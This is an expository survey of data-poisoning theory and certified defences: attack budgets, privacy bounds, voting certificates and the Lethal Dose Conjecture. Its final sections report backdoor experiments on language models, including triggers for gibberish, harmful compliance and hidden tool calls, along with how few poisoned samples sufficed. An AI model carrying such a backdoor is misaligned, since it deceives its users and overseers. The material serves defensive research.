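The square-root budget applies to deterministic learners, where the training set alone determines whether the bad event happens. Suppose a mail filter ignores its training data and tosses a biased coin to decide how to label all messages. The bad event is that it labels everything spam, which happens with probability μ = 1%. Otherwise, it labels everything legitimate. Replacing all of the training messages would leave μ unchanged. The attack fails only because the adversary cannot change the coin toss. If the toss counted as one more sample, replacing it would be enough to force the bad event.

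Many training programs use random numbers, for example to set a neural network's initial weights or to shuffle the data. This randomness doesn't automatically protect a learner. A majority filter, for instance, still outputs the majority label if it reads its messages in random order. Randomness helps only if it weakens the training data's influence on the bad event.

### Events that the data still settle

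Let q(T) be the probability, over the learner's own random numbers, that training on the set T produces the bad event. For a deterministic learner, q(T) is 0 or 1. For the coin-tossing filter, it is 1% for every T. The starting probability μ is the average of q(T) over honest training sets.

Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that their attack also works on randomised learners if the bad property concerns the distribution of models the learner produces, rather than a single model. For example, the property could be "trained on this set, the learner mislabels the invoice in more than half of its runs". Whether this is true depends only on the training set. If it is true of 1% of honest training sets, then replacing 3,035 of a million samples makes it true 99% of the time, and the learner mislabels the invoice in at least 49.5% of attacked runs.

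The theorem therefore guarantees only that the adversary can raise q(T) to values that honest training sets already produce occasionally. If q(T) is close to 1% for practically every honest training set, the theorem does not guarantee that the adversary can raise it much higher.

### A minimum budget from differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much any one sample can influence a randomised computation. A learner is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in one sample and any event E,

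P(L(T) has E) ≤ e^ε · P(L(T′) has E).

This ε is a privacy parameter, not the error limit of PAC learning. With ε = 0.01, replacing one sample can raise the probability of an event by a factor of at most about 1.01.

The bound for k replacements follows by making them one at a time. Each step multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so all k together multiply it by at most e^(kε). This property is known as group privacy. It holds for every honest set T and every poisoned set T′ within distance k, however cleverly the adversary chooses T′, provided that the adversary doesn't see the learner's random numbers. Averaging over honest training sets, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad event to at most e^(kε)μ. To force the event with confidence 1 − δ, it therefore needs

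k ≥ ln((1 − δ)/μ)/ε.

For ε = 0.01 and μ = δ = 1%, this is 460 replacements, whatever the size of the data set.

The definition actually guarantees more, because it also applies to the event that the attack fails. The probability of failure can shrink by a factor of at most e^ε per replacement, and this becomes the tighter limit once the bad event is more likely than not. Going from 1% to 50% takes at least 391 replacements, and going from 50% to 99% takes about as many again, so the adversary needs 783 in total. (The resulting limit is a concave function of the starting probability, so it survives averaging over training sets.)

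A fixed ε is most valuable for small data sets. With 10,000 samples, 304 replacements are enough to force such an event on any deterministic learner, so a guarantee against 460 replacements is an improvement. With a million samples, a deterministic majority filter already withstands 2,325 replacements at these settings, and 3,035 are enough to force the event on any deterministic learner. By the simple formula, a private learner needs ε below about 0.0015 to guarantee protection against more than 3,035 replacements.

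### What privacy costs in accuracy

A learner that barely reacts to any one sample needs many samples to learn anything. With 101 messages and ε = 0.01, replacing the whole training set changes the probability of any event by a factor of at most e^1.01, or about 2.7. If such a filter, trained only on spam, labels everything spam in 90% of its runs, it must do the same in at least 72% of its runs when trained only on legitimate mail.

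With more data, the drawback can be small. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that picks one of m rules at random, favouring those with few training errors. Each rule's probability is proportional to e^(−t × training error), where the designer chooses t. This is the exponential mechanism from the privacy literature. A large t makes the learner pick the rule with the lowest training error almost every time, and t = 0 makes every rule equally likely.

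Replacing one of n samples changes each rule's training error by at most 1/n. Each rule's weight therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(t/n), and so does the sum of all the weights. The probability of picking a given rule changes by a factor of at most e^(2t/n), so setting t = εn/2 makes the learner ε-private. Chornomaz and colleagues show that the learner's expected training error exceeds that of the best rule by at most ln(m)/t, which is 2 ln(m)/(εn) for this value of t.

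For a choice among 1,000 rules, with μ = δ = 1%, this gives:

| Samples n | Privacy parameter ε | Replacements needed, simple bound | Extra training error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 460 | 13.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 460 | 0.14 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 9,191 | 2.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 45,952 | 13.8 points |

The upper bound on the extra error is proportional to the share of replaced samples that the guarantee covers. For 460 replacements, the bound is a hundred times as high with 10,000 samples as with a million.

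### How many inputs an adversary can attack

The attacks described so far start with one chosen input on which the learner already fails with some probability μ. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, note that these attacks do not show what share of all inputs is vulnerable. To measure this share, they draw the target at random. The adversary sees the training set, the target and its true label, and then replaces up to a share η of the samples, so it can prepare a different poisoned set for every target. The learner's error is the probability that it mislabels the target.

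Gao and colleagues had shown that learning is still possible under such attacks if the poisoned share shrinks to zero as the data set grows. Their simplest defence trains on a small random subsample. If the adversary replaces k of n samples, a subsample of √(n/k) contains any poisoned sample with probability at most √(k/n). With a million samples and 3,035 replacements, which would be enough to force almost any event on a deterministic learner, the subsample has 18 samples and contains no poisoned ones in at least 94% of runs.

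With this defence, the learner discards nearly all of its data, but the subsample grows as n/k grows, so the error still falls to zero. The defence also depends on hiding the choice of subsample. An adversary who knows which 18 samples the learner will use can control the result by replacing those 18. Against adversaries who see the random numbers, Gao and colleagues use a vote among many models instead. Their proofs for both defences assume that some rule in the class fits the distribution perfectly.

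If the adversary controls a fixed share of the data, the error no longer goes to zero, and its size depends on how flexible the class of rules is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number d for which rules in the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. For example, straight lines that separate points in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can produce every labelling of three points that do not lie on one line but cannot do this for any set of four points.

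Hanneke and colleagues show that the best achievable error is of order dη when a perfect rule exists. The lower bound comes from rare inputs. Suppose mail comes in d kinds with unrelated labels. One kind is very common, and each of the others makes up a share η/2 of all mail. A rare kind then appears about ηn/2 times in the training set, so the adversary can usually relabel every example of it. This leaves the learner with no reliable information about that kind's label, even if its random numbers are hidden from the adversary. The adversary can do this to whichever rare kind the target belongs to, and the rare kinds together make up a share (d − 1)η/2 of all mail.

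A deterministic learner that votes over separate blocks of data comes within a constant factor of this lower bound, but the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the lower bound is 0.03% and the upper bound is 42%. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants.

This robustness is consistent with the square-root attack, even though the learner is deterministic. Suppose an adversary who can replace 10,000 of a million samples fails at least half the time to cause an error on a given input. By the two-step bound, the probability of an error on that input without tampering must be below 10^(−76). A deterministic learner can therefore resist such an adversary on most inputs only if errors on those inputs are practically impossible without tampering.

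### Predicting a coin that somebody has tampered with

Often no rule fits real data perfectly, because the same input can have different labels. Learning theorists call this the agnostic setting. Hanneke and colleagues reduce it to a simple game. All inputs look the same, and each label is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability p. The learner sees n tosses and predicts the next one. The adversary sees all n + 1 tosses and may then change a share η of the first n. The majority filter is an example of a learner in this game, with 1 meaning "spam".

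If the learner were given p, its best strategy would be to always predict the more likely label, which would be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), or half the time at p = 50%. The question is how far above this minimum the adversary can push the error.

If the learner is deterministic, an attacker can raise the probability of a chosen outcome to almost 100%. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after seeing honest tosses of a coin with bias p. A learner that predicts 1 after seeing only zeros is always wrong at p = 0, so assume F(0) = 0 and, for the same reason, F(1) = 1. F is a polynomial in p, so it is continuous and equals one half at some bias p*.

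At that bias, the events "predicts 0" and "predicts 1" each start with a probability of 50%. The adversary looks at the next toss and forces the opposite prediction. By the square-root bound, 2,107 replacements in a million tosses make the prediction wrong 99% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues use √(n ln(2n)) replacements, or about 3,800, to get the adversary's probability of failure down from 1% to order 1/n. Their main theorem states only that a deterministic learner can end up with at least twice the minimum error, but the proof gives an error close to 1.

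The adversary can also start from a coin that is easier to predict. If p is 40% and the learner's critical bias is 50%, the adversary first changes about 10% of the tosses so that they look like tosses of a fair coin, then uses the square-root attack. The minimum error is 40%, but the attack makes the learner wrong almost every time.

### Randomised learners and the poisoned coin

A randomised learner can do much better in the same game. In one defence that Chornomaz and colleagues describe, the learner picks about 1/η of the tosses at random and predicts their majority. With η = 1% and a million tosses, it picks 101. The adversary changes 10,000 tosses, but on average only one of them is among the 101. Changing one toss reverses the majority of 101 fair tosses only about 8% of the time. At p = 50%, the adversary therefore raises the error from 50% to about 58%, whereas it could make a learner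 that uses the majority of all million tosses wrong practically every time.

The learner again loses some accuracy in exchange for this robustness. If p is 40%, the subsample has a majority of ones in about 2% of honest runs, as in the original mail filter with 101 messages. A majority vote over the whole million would practically never make this mistake.

In general, the method adds an error of order √η, and the poisoned-coin argument shows that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The argument again uses F(p), which for a randomised learner is also averaged over its random numbers. For example, if η = 1%, then √η is 10%, and the relevant biases are between 40% and 60%.

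At p = 60%, predicting 0 instead of 1 raises the error from 40% to 60%. If the learner's error on honest data is less than 5 points above the minimum, it must therefore predict 1 more than 75% of the time. By the same reasoning, it must predict 1 less than 25% of the time at p = 40%. F rises by at least 50 points between these two biases. The range from p = 40% to p = 60% contains ten steps of 2 points each, so F must rise by 5 points or more on at least one of them.

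The adversary chooses the bias p* in the middle of that step. If the next toss is a 1, the adversary changes about 1% of the training tosses to imitate a coin with bias p* − 1%, which makes the learner less likely to predict 1. If the next toss is a 0, the adversary imitates a coin with bias p* + 1%. When p* is 50%, the learner's error is the average of 1 − F(49%) and F(51%). That equals 50% plus half the rise of F over the step, or at least 52.5%. For other values of p*, the error also exceeds the minimum by at least half the rise.

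Every learner therefore has an excess error of at least 5 points on honest data or at least 2.5 points under attack. For general η, there are about 1/√η steps, so the steepest one rises by order √η. A learner can't avoid this, because changing its output more gradually would cause too many mistakes on honest data, and changing it abruptly would let the adversary attack at that point.

With d different coins, each one appears in about n/d of the samples. The adversary uses its whole budget on the coin it is targeting, so it controls a share dη of that coin's tosses and adds an error of order √(dη). If the adversary set all the biases by a pattern, the learner might guess one coin's bias from the others, so Chornomaz and colleagues draw each bias independently at random from a distribution that is hard for every learner. They prove a lower bound of √(dη)/36 for any class of rules with VC dimension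 d.

More data does not remove this error. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the adversary can add an error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

A subsample is not enough for richer classes of rules, because a few changed samples may greatly alter an ordinary learner's output. Chornomaz and colleagues instead use the exponential mechanism, in which a larger t favours the best rule but gives the poisoned samples more influence. To balance the two resulting errors when choosing among m rules, they set t = √(ln(m)/η), which limits the excess error to about 5√(η ln m), plus a term that vanishes as n grows. With 1,000 rules, a million samples and 100 replacements, the limit is about 14 percentage points.

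For infinite classes, the learner first uses a small random subsample to narrow the class down to finitely many representative rules. This gives an excess error of at most 36√(dη) ln(e/(dη)), which matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. This upper bound describes how the excess error grows with dη, but it is of little use for actual data sets because, even for d = 1, it is below 100% only if η is under about four in a million.

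### Random numbers that the adversary can see

A randomised learner would seem to lose its protection if the adversary sees the random seed before choosing the replacements. Once the seed is fixed, the learner is deterministic, and the square-root attack applies. The subsampling filter does lose its protection this way. If the adversary knows which 101 messages it will use, ten replacements are enough to make it wrong about 98% of the time.

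Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any error guarantee achievable against adversaries who can't see the learner's random numbers is also achievable against those who can, but the learner has to use its randomness differently. Let A(T) be the probability that the original learner, trained on T, labels the target as spam. The new learner draws a single random number r between 0 and 1 and labels the target as spam if r ≤ A(T).

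On honest data, this gives the same error as before. But the adversary gains nothing from seeing r, because its best plan for every r is to push A(T) as far as possible towards the wrong label. Suppose the target is spam and the adversary can lower A(T) from 50% to 42%. The attack changes the result only when r is between 42% and 50%, which is 8% of seeds. Below 42% the learner is still right, and above 50% it would be wrong even without the attack. By the same argument, the privacy bound on forcing an error on a chosen input also holds when the adversary sees the seed, as long as the learner uses its randomness in this way.

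The table shows the probability of an error on the target for filters with a million training messages, half of them spam:

| Filter | 10 replacements | 3,035 replacements | 10,000 replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all messages | 50.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Majority of 101 random messages, choice hidden | 50.0% | 52.4% | 58.0% |
| Majority of 101 random messages, choice visible | about 98% | 100% | 100% |
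| Visible r, compared with A(T) for the 101-message filter | 50.0% | 52.4% | 58.0% |

The square-root theorem holds for the filter in the last row. For each fixed seed r, the filter is deterministic, and the bad event has probability μᵣ over the draw of the training set before any attack. The budget depends on μᵣ, not on the 50% error without an attack, which is the average of μᵣ over all seeds.

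Suppose r = 0.3 and the target is spam. An honest training set has a spam share within a fraction of a percentage point of 50%, so A(T) is very close to 50% and the filter correctly labels the target spam. The filter labels it legitimate only if A(T) falls below 30%, which requires a spam share below about 47.4%. The probability of such a share in an honest draw of a million messages is below 10^(−500). For a probability this small, the square-root formula gives a budget of roughly 26,000 replacements, and the adversary does need about that many.

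For nearly every seed, μᵣ is therefore extremely close to 0 or 1. With 3,035 replacements, the adversary can lower A(T) by only 2.4 points, so it changes the outcome for 2.4% of seeds. The filter that ignores its data is the extreme case, where μᵣ is exactly 0 or 1 for every seed and no number of replacements can change the outcome.

This also explains why the argument against deterministic learners, which chooses a coin whose bias is the learner's critical bias, fails here. The filter in the last row has a different critical bias for each seed, about 44% for r = 0.1 and about 56% for r = 0.9. As Chornomaz and colleagues stress, the distribution of the data is fixed before the learner draws its seed, and no single bias can be critical for more than a small share of the seeds.

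### Why average error can stay low

Under malicious and "nasty" noise, the increase in overall error stays proportional to the noise rate η. One reason is that the adversary doesn't know which input the model will have to classify, so it must choose one poisoned training set for all inputs.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* gives a short proof of the classic limit for malicious noise. Suppose there are only two kinds of mail, and the learner knows how to label the first but not the second. The second kind makes up a share ε of all mail. Whenever the adversary controls a sample, it inserts a message of the second kind with the wrong label. If the noise rate η is ε/(1 + ε), the learner sees the second kind with both labels equally often and can't tell which is right. No learner can therefore guarantee an error below ε at this noise rate. With η = 1%, ε is about 1.01%.

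The adversary has made one kind of mail unlearnable, but this kind is only about 1% of all mail. That is enough if the adversary cares about only one input of that kind.

Knowing the target also makes more inputs vulnerable. Suppose one common kind of mail makes up 90% of the total, and 20 rare kinds make up 0.5% each. An adversary that may replace 1% of the samples can remove all examples of about two rare kinds from the training set. If it doesn't know the target, the learner has to guess only on those kinds, which are about 1% of future mail. If it knows the target, it can remove whichever rare kind the target belongs to, so all 20 rare kinds, or 10% of future mail, are at risk. The factor d in the targeted error dη comes from this difference.

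The difference is greatest when no perfect rule exists. If half of all mail is spam and the messages are otherwise indistinguishable, a filter that gives every message the same label has an overall error of 50%. Nasty noise can't change this, because either label is wrong half of the time. But an adversary that knows whether the next message is spam can make a deterministic majority filter output the wrong label for it. The filter is then wrong on almost every target, even though each poisoned model has an overall error of 50%.

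## Training methods that guarantee a minimum budget

Differentially private learners use random numbers to guarantee a minimum budget. A deterministic learner can also guarantee one if it limits how much each sample can affect the result. Its guarantee is a certificate, a proof that a particular prediction cannot change unless the adversary alters more than a stated number of training samples. A certificate does not prove that the prediction is right.

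### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a method that many later certificates build on. The learner splits the training set into disjoint parts, trains a model on each part and outputs the label that gets the most votes from these models. Each sample belongs to only one part, so adding or deleting it can change at most one vote.

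Suppose 250 models vote on an invoice, 175 for "legitimate" and 75 for "spam". Each vote that moves from "legitimate" to "spam" narrows the gap of 100 by two, so the adversary must change 50 parts to produce a tie. The certificate is half the gap, rounded down. If ties go to the rival label, the gap is first reduced by 1, which gives 49 here. The proof assumes the worst case, in which altering one sample lets the adversary choose a model's vote, so it holds for any kind of model that depends only on its own part. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the samples in each part and fixing the random seed before training.

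The learner assigns each sample to a part based on the sample's content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. The adversary therefore cannot move a sample to another part by adding, deleting or reordering other samples. But a replacement deletes a sample from one part and may add the new one to another, so it can change two votes. Each changed vote can narrow the gap by two, so 25 replacements may be enough to close a gap of 100 votes. Levine and Feizi count insertions and deletions separately, so each replacement counts as two changes toward their budget.

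If the adversary can only flip labels, the learner can assign samples to parts without using their labels, so that each flip affects only one part. Assigning samples by their position in the list also limits a replacement to one part, but a single deletion could shift every later sample into a different part.

The certificate still holds if the adversary has already poisoned the training set. If the poisoned set is within 50 insertions and deletions of the clean one, the clean set is also within 50 of the poisoned one, so both lead to the same prediction.

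The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a small share of the data. In 2020, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against more than 500 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they could certify at least half against only nine insertions or deletions.

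*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtains somewhat larger certificates without giving each model more data. The method cuts the training set into smaller pieces and uses each piece in several models. If each piece goes into ten models, there are 2,500 models instead of 250, and the same 70–30 split gives a gap of 1,000 votes. Altering one piece affects ten models, which could narrow the gap by 20. But if three of those ten already predict "spam", only the other seven can switch, and the gap can narrow by only 14.

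If every piece were like this, the adversary would have to alter 72 pieces instead of 50. In practice, some pieces matter more than others, and the certificate must hold even if the adversary picks those. On CIFAR-10, Finite Aggregation raised the share of test images with a given certificate by at most 3.9 percentage points, and it requires training several times as many models.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

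With more parts, the adversary must change more votes, but each model has less data to learn from. Suppose a model needs n₀ clean samples to get the target right clearly more often than wrong. A training set of N samples can then be split into N/n₀ useful parts, and the vote withstands a number of changes proportional to N/n₀. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that no method can beat this by more than a constant factor.

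More precisely, n₀ is the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner predicts the most likely label of the target with at least a fixed probability τ. According to the conjecture, an adversary can reduce any learner to random guessing on that target with, on average, at most a constant times N/n₀ insertions and deletions. The conjecture covers only learners that depend on their data in a reasonable way. This excludes counterexamples such as a filter that calls everything spam, which is right about every spam message without any training.

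A simple example illustrates one of the cases Wang and colleagues proved. Suppose mail comes in 200 equally common kinds with unrelated labels, so a learner that has never seen the target's kind has to guess its label and is right half the time. A sample of 102 messages has a 40% chance of containing that kind, which makes the learner right 70% of the time, so n₀ is 102 when τ is 70%.

In a training set of 50,000 messages, about 250 are of the target's kind. If the adversary gives each of them a random label, about 125 labels change and the learner can only guess the target's label. When 490 models, each trained on a separate part of 102 messages, vote on the label, the typical gap is 196 votes, so the adversary must change at least 98 labels to close it. For this task, no learner can withstand many more label changes than the vote does.

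Wang and colleagues also proved the conjecture for two other kinds of task. In one, the learner knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn each group's label. In the other, the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. A target there that is almost equally far from the two nearest class centres takes more clean samples to learn, and proportionally fewer poisons can make the learner fail on it.

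The proofs compare the true distribution with a similar one in which the target has a different label. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the two. Telling them apart with a fixed advantage τ takes at least τ/Δ samples, while making N samples from one look like samples from the other takes an average of ΔN replacements. The harder the distributions are to tell apart, the fewer replacements it takes to disguise one as the other. A general proof would have to show that every task requiring many samples has such a close alternative, or use another argument.

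Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the general conjecture since 2022. The closest proved result is from Hanneke and colleagues, who established an error rate of order dη for targeted poisoning when a perfect rule exists. Here d is the VC dimension and η is the poisoned share. A learner with n clean samples typically has an error of order d/n, which becomes dη if each part has about 1/η samples. But their result averages over targets, whereas the conjecture concerns each target separately.

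*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture also does not apply directly to attacks on overall accuracy, because one poisoned training set may not work against many targets at once.

If the conjecture is true, a much stronger defence would have to come from models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models on automatically varied copies of the training images. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of changes the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a set of German traffic sign images.

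### Why the square-root attack does not contradict this

A vote among deterministic models is a deterministic learner, so the square-root bound applies to it. But the number of replacements the vote withstands grows in proportion to N, while the number the attack needs grows only like √N if the starting probability μ is fixed. For large enough N, the vote seems to withstand more replacements than the attack needs.

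Take 50,000 samples in 250 parts of 200, and suppose each part's model is wrong about the target with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The vote fails only if at least half of the models are wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most

e^(−2 × 250 × 0.2²) = e^(−20),

or about two in a billion. With μ = e^(−20), the formula √(n ln(1/μ)/2) gives an average budget of about 707 replacements. Typically, 175 models are right and 75 wrong, so the adversary must change 50 parts to close the gap. A vote that requires at least 50 replacements is consistent with an attack that succeeds with 707. (The exact μ is about three in 100 billion, which raises the budget to 778.)

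The table shows what happens as the data set grows while each part keeps 200 samples. Its figures are for a learner that assigns samples to parts by position, so each replacement affects one part. If the learner assigns them by content, the minimum number of replacements is half the number of parts to change.

| Samples N | Parts | Parts to change to close the typical gap | Average budget for the vote, using the Hoeffding bound for μ | Average budget if μ were 1% |
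|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 250 | 50 | 707 | 339 |
| 500,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 7,071 | 1,073 |
| 5,000,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 70,711 | 3,393 |

With five million samples, the adversary needs at least 5,000 replacements. If μ were 1%, 3,393 would be enough, but μ is far smaller because each additional part makes an accidental failure less likely. Since μ shrinks exponentially with N, the square-root formula gives a constant share of the data, here about 1.4%.

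The figures 50 and 707 still differ because we don't know how easily each model changes its vote. If we count whole parts instead of samples, n is 250 and the formula gives √(250 × 20/2) = 50, which is the number of parts in the typical gap. The adversary needs about 50 replacements if one is enough to change a model's vote, and more if the models are harder to change.

This protection depends on the target. If each model is wrong with probability 0.48, the typical gap is ten votes, so changing five parts is enough to close it. Even without an attack, this vote is wrong in about 28% of runs, and it would almost always be wrong if each model's error probability were well above one half.

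### Fewer parts, or better use of them

The assumption that one altered sample can change a model's vote is often far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label flips each model withstands. For each part of the training data, it computes how many flips it takes to move the model's prediction to each other label, then searches in polynomial time for the combination with the fewest total flips that overturns the ensemble's vote.

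On CIFAR-10, a vote among ten models withstood at least 219 label flips for half of the correctly classified test images, compared with 173 for a vote among 1,000 models. Under the old assumption, no certificate for ten models could exceed five flips. For some images, a single model trained on all the data withstood up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

These results make heavy splitting look less necessary, but they cover only label flips. They also depend on strong regularisation, a restriction during training that keeps a model from relying heavily on a few labels. With weak regularisation, splitting into more parts still gave larger certificates. The main calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which finite networks approximate more closely as they get wider.

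Splitting can also fail because there is too little data to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another, where the adversary may change labels or links. Its version of the vote theorem multiplies the number of changes by the number of parts each change can affect. For example, moving a link deletes one link and adds another, so it can affect two parts.

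On a citation data set with seven classes, splitting the labels into 281 parts left an average of four labelled papers in each. Splitting them into only 80 parts already reduced accuracy to about 40%, compared with 79% for a model trained on undivided data. When Gosch and colleagues split the links instead, the vote was less accurate than a model that ignores links and so cannot be poisoned by changing them.

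The remedy is to let each model add guessed labels and links to its own part of the data. The certificate remains valid because the guesses depend only on data in that part and data the adversary cannot change. This brought accuracy back to roughly 70–80%. The method relies on linked items usually belonging to the same class, and guessing links takes a lot of computation on large networks.

### Exact certificates for ordinary training

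All these voting methods change how the learner works. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies ordinary training of a single model. The method represents the adversary's choices, every training step and the final test as one large system of equations and inequalities. Yes-or-no variables record which samples the adversary changes. A solver then searches for the changes that do the most damage.

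Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver also keeps an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do. When the damage from the best attack found equals this limit, the result is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, although it may overstate the possible damage.

Sosnin and colleagues tested models with a single linear layer on data sets of 80 to 320 training samples, with a one-hour time limit. On a set of 100 points in two interlocking half-moons, the solver proved its attack was the best possible only when the budget was below six label flips. Each certificate holds only for a fixed random seed and sample order. Earlier methods that overestimate the adversary's effect at each training step ran faster but certified none of the test accuracy in these experiments.

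The exact calculation in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) also takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For larger data sets, the paper splits the data, calculates the exact number of label changes needed for each part and adds these numbers to get a lower bound.

### Generated text and tool calls

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token influences the next, so a poisoned sample that changes the first token can change the whole answer. In Ghitu and Wicker (2026), *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, the models vote on each token before any continues to the next. The certificate for a passage is the smallest of its tokens' certificates.

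Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between preventing any change and preventing a particular harmful output. Suppose that of 500 models, 300 vote for the correct next word, 150 for a harmless synonym and 50 for a dangerous alternative. Moving 75 votes from the correct word to the synonym would make them tie, but it would take 125 to make the dangerous word tie with the correct one. A certificate against a specific harmful output can therefore be much larger than one against any change.

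In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker trained language models to choose the right external tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each part. For the median request, an adversary would need at least 249 insertions or deletions to change the models' vote to a different valid tool call, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 parts. A replacement counts as two changes, so the certificate covers about 124 replacements.

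The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel on enough processors could bring it back to 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made responses about six times faster, but reduced the median certificate to 163 changes and accuracy to 54%.

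Certificates for free text were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained three language models with one to four billion parameters. The basic vote guaranteed that an average of about six tokens at the start of an answer would stay the same after one change to the data, but only half a token or less after nine changes.

The vote also helped against attacks that poisoned far more data than these guarantees cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with an existing attack, its highest success rate was 49% against a single model and 6% against the vote. An attack designed specifically against the vote might succeed more often.

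The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 tool-calling models start from the same pretrained model, so a poisoned document in its pretraining data could affect every vote. This is a practical concern because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies, Gal and collaborators, 2025) found that about 250 such documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested.

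## Experiments on how many poisoned samples change a model

The proofs cover every possible bad event, but experimenters usually study one kind, the backdoor. This is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Experimenters mix a chosen number of poisoned samples into the training data, train the model and test how often the trigger produces the behaviour.

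Such an experiment tests one learner, one event and one way of writing the poisoned samples. If 250 samples work, the smallest sufficient number is at most 250, but if 100 fail, a different set of 100 might still have worked.

### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common guideline for using computing power well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, for eight set-ups in total. For each set-up, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and they ran each combination with three random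 seeds.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, of text the model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The number of poisoned documents was the same across model sizes, but larger models were trained on more clean text, so the poison was a smaller share of their data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

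The results also limit how fast the number of poisoned samples required can grow. For this poison, it lies between 100 and 250 in every set-up. If it had grown in proportion to √n, it would have risen 6.6-fold from the smallest corpus (6 billion tokens) to the largest (260 billion), and the largest model would have required more than 650 poisoned samples. In the experiments, 250 were enough for that model.

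The pretraining runs alone can't show that extra clean data has no effect on a given model, because the models grew along with the data, and a larger model may learn from fewer examples. Among the 600-million-parameter models, the amount of data varied only fourfold. If the required number of poisoned samples grew with the square root of the amount of data, it would only have doubled, and it could have done so while staying between 100 and 250.

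### More clean data for the same model

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller data set, takes little enough compute to test this directly. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, with a backdoor that switched the language of the answer. At all three sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. If the number required were proportional to the square root of the data set's size, it would have grown tenfold from the smallest set to the largest.

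They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this time with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The curve they fitted to those runs puts 80% success at about 30 poisoned samples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. (They warn that other formulas could fit the same points.)

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, had a much larger effect. With 1,000 samples, lowering it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The "near-constant" count therefore holds when the amount of clean data changes, but only for a given training recipe.

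Two fine-tuning experiments from 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned samples matters, but they give very different numbers. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean samples separately. Their backdoor made the model take a hidden extra action with an external tool, and they counted it as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples reached that level, even where 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned samples and showed no steady trend with the poison rate. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, which is a weaker test of dilution than a hundredfold change.

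*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The backdoor's success rate reached about 50% when 19 of roughly 550 training samples were poisoned, and passed 90% when 23 were.

Between them, these experiments put the number anywhere from about 20 to 1,000, depending on the behaviour, the model and the training method.

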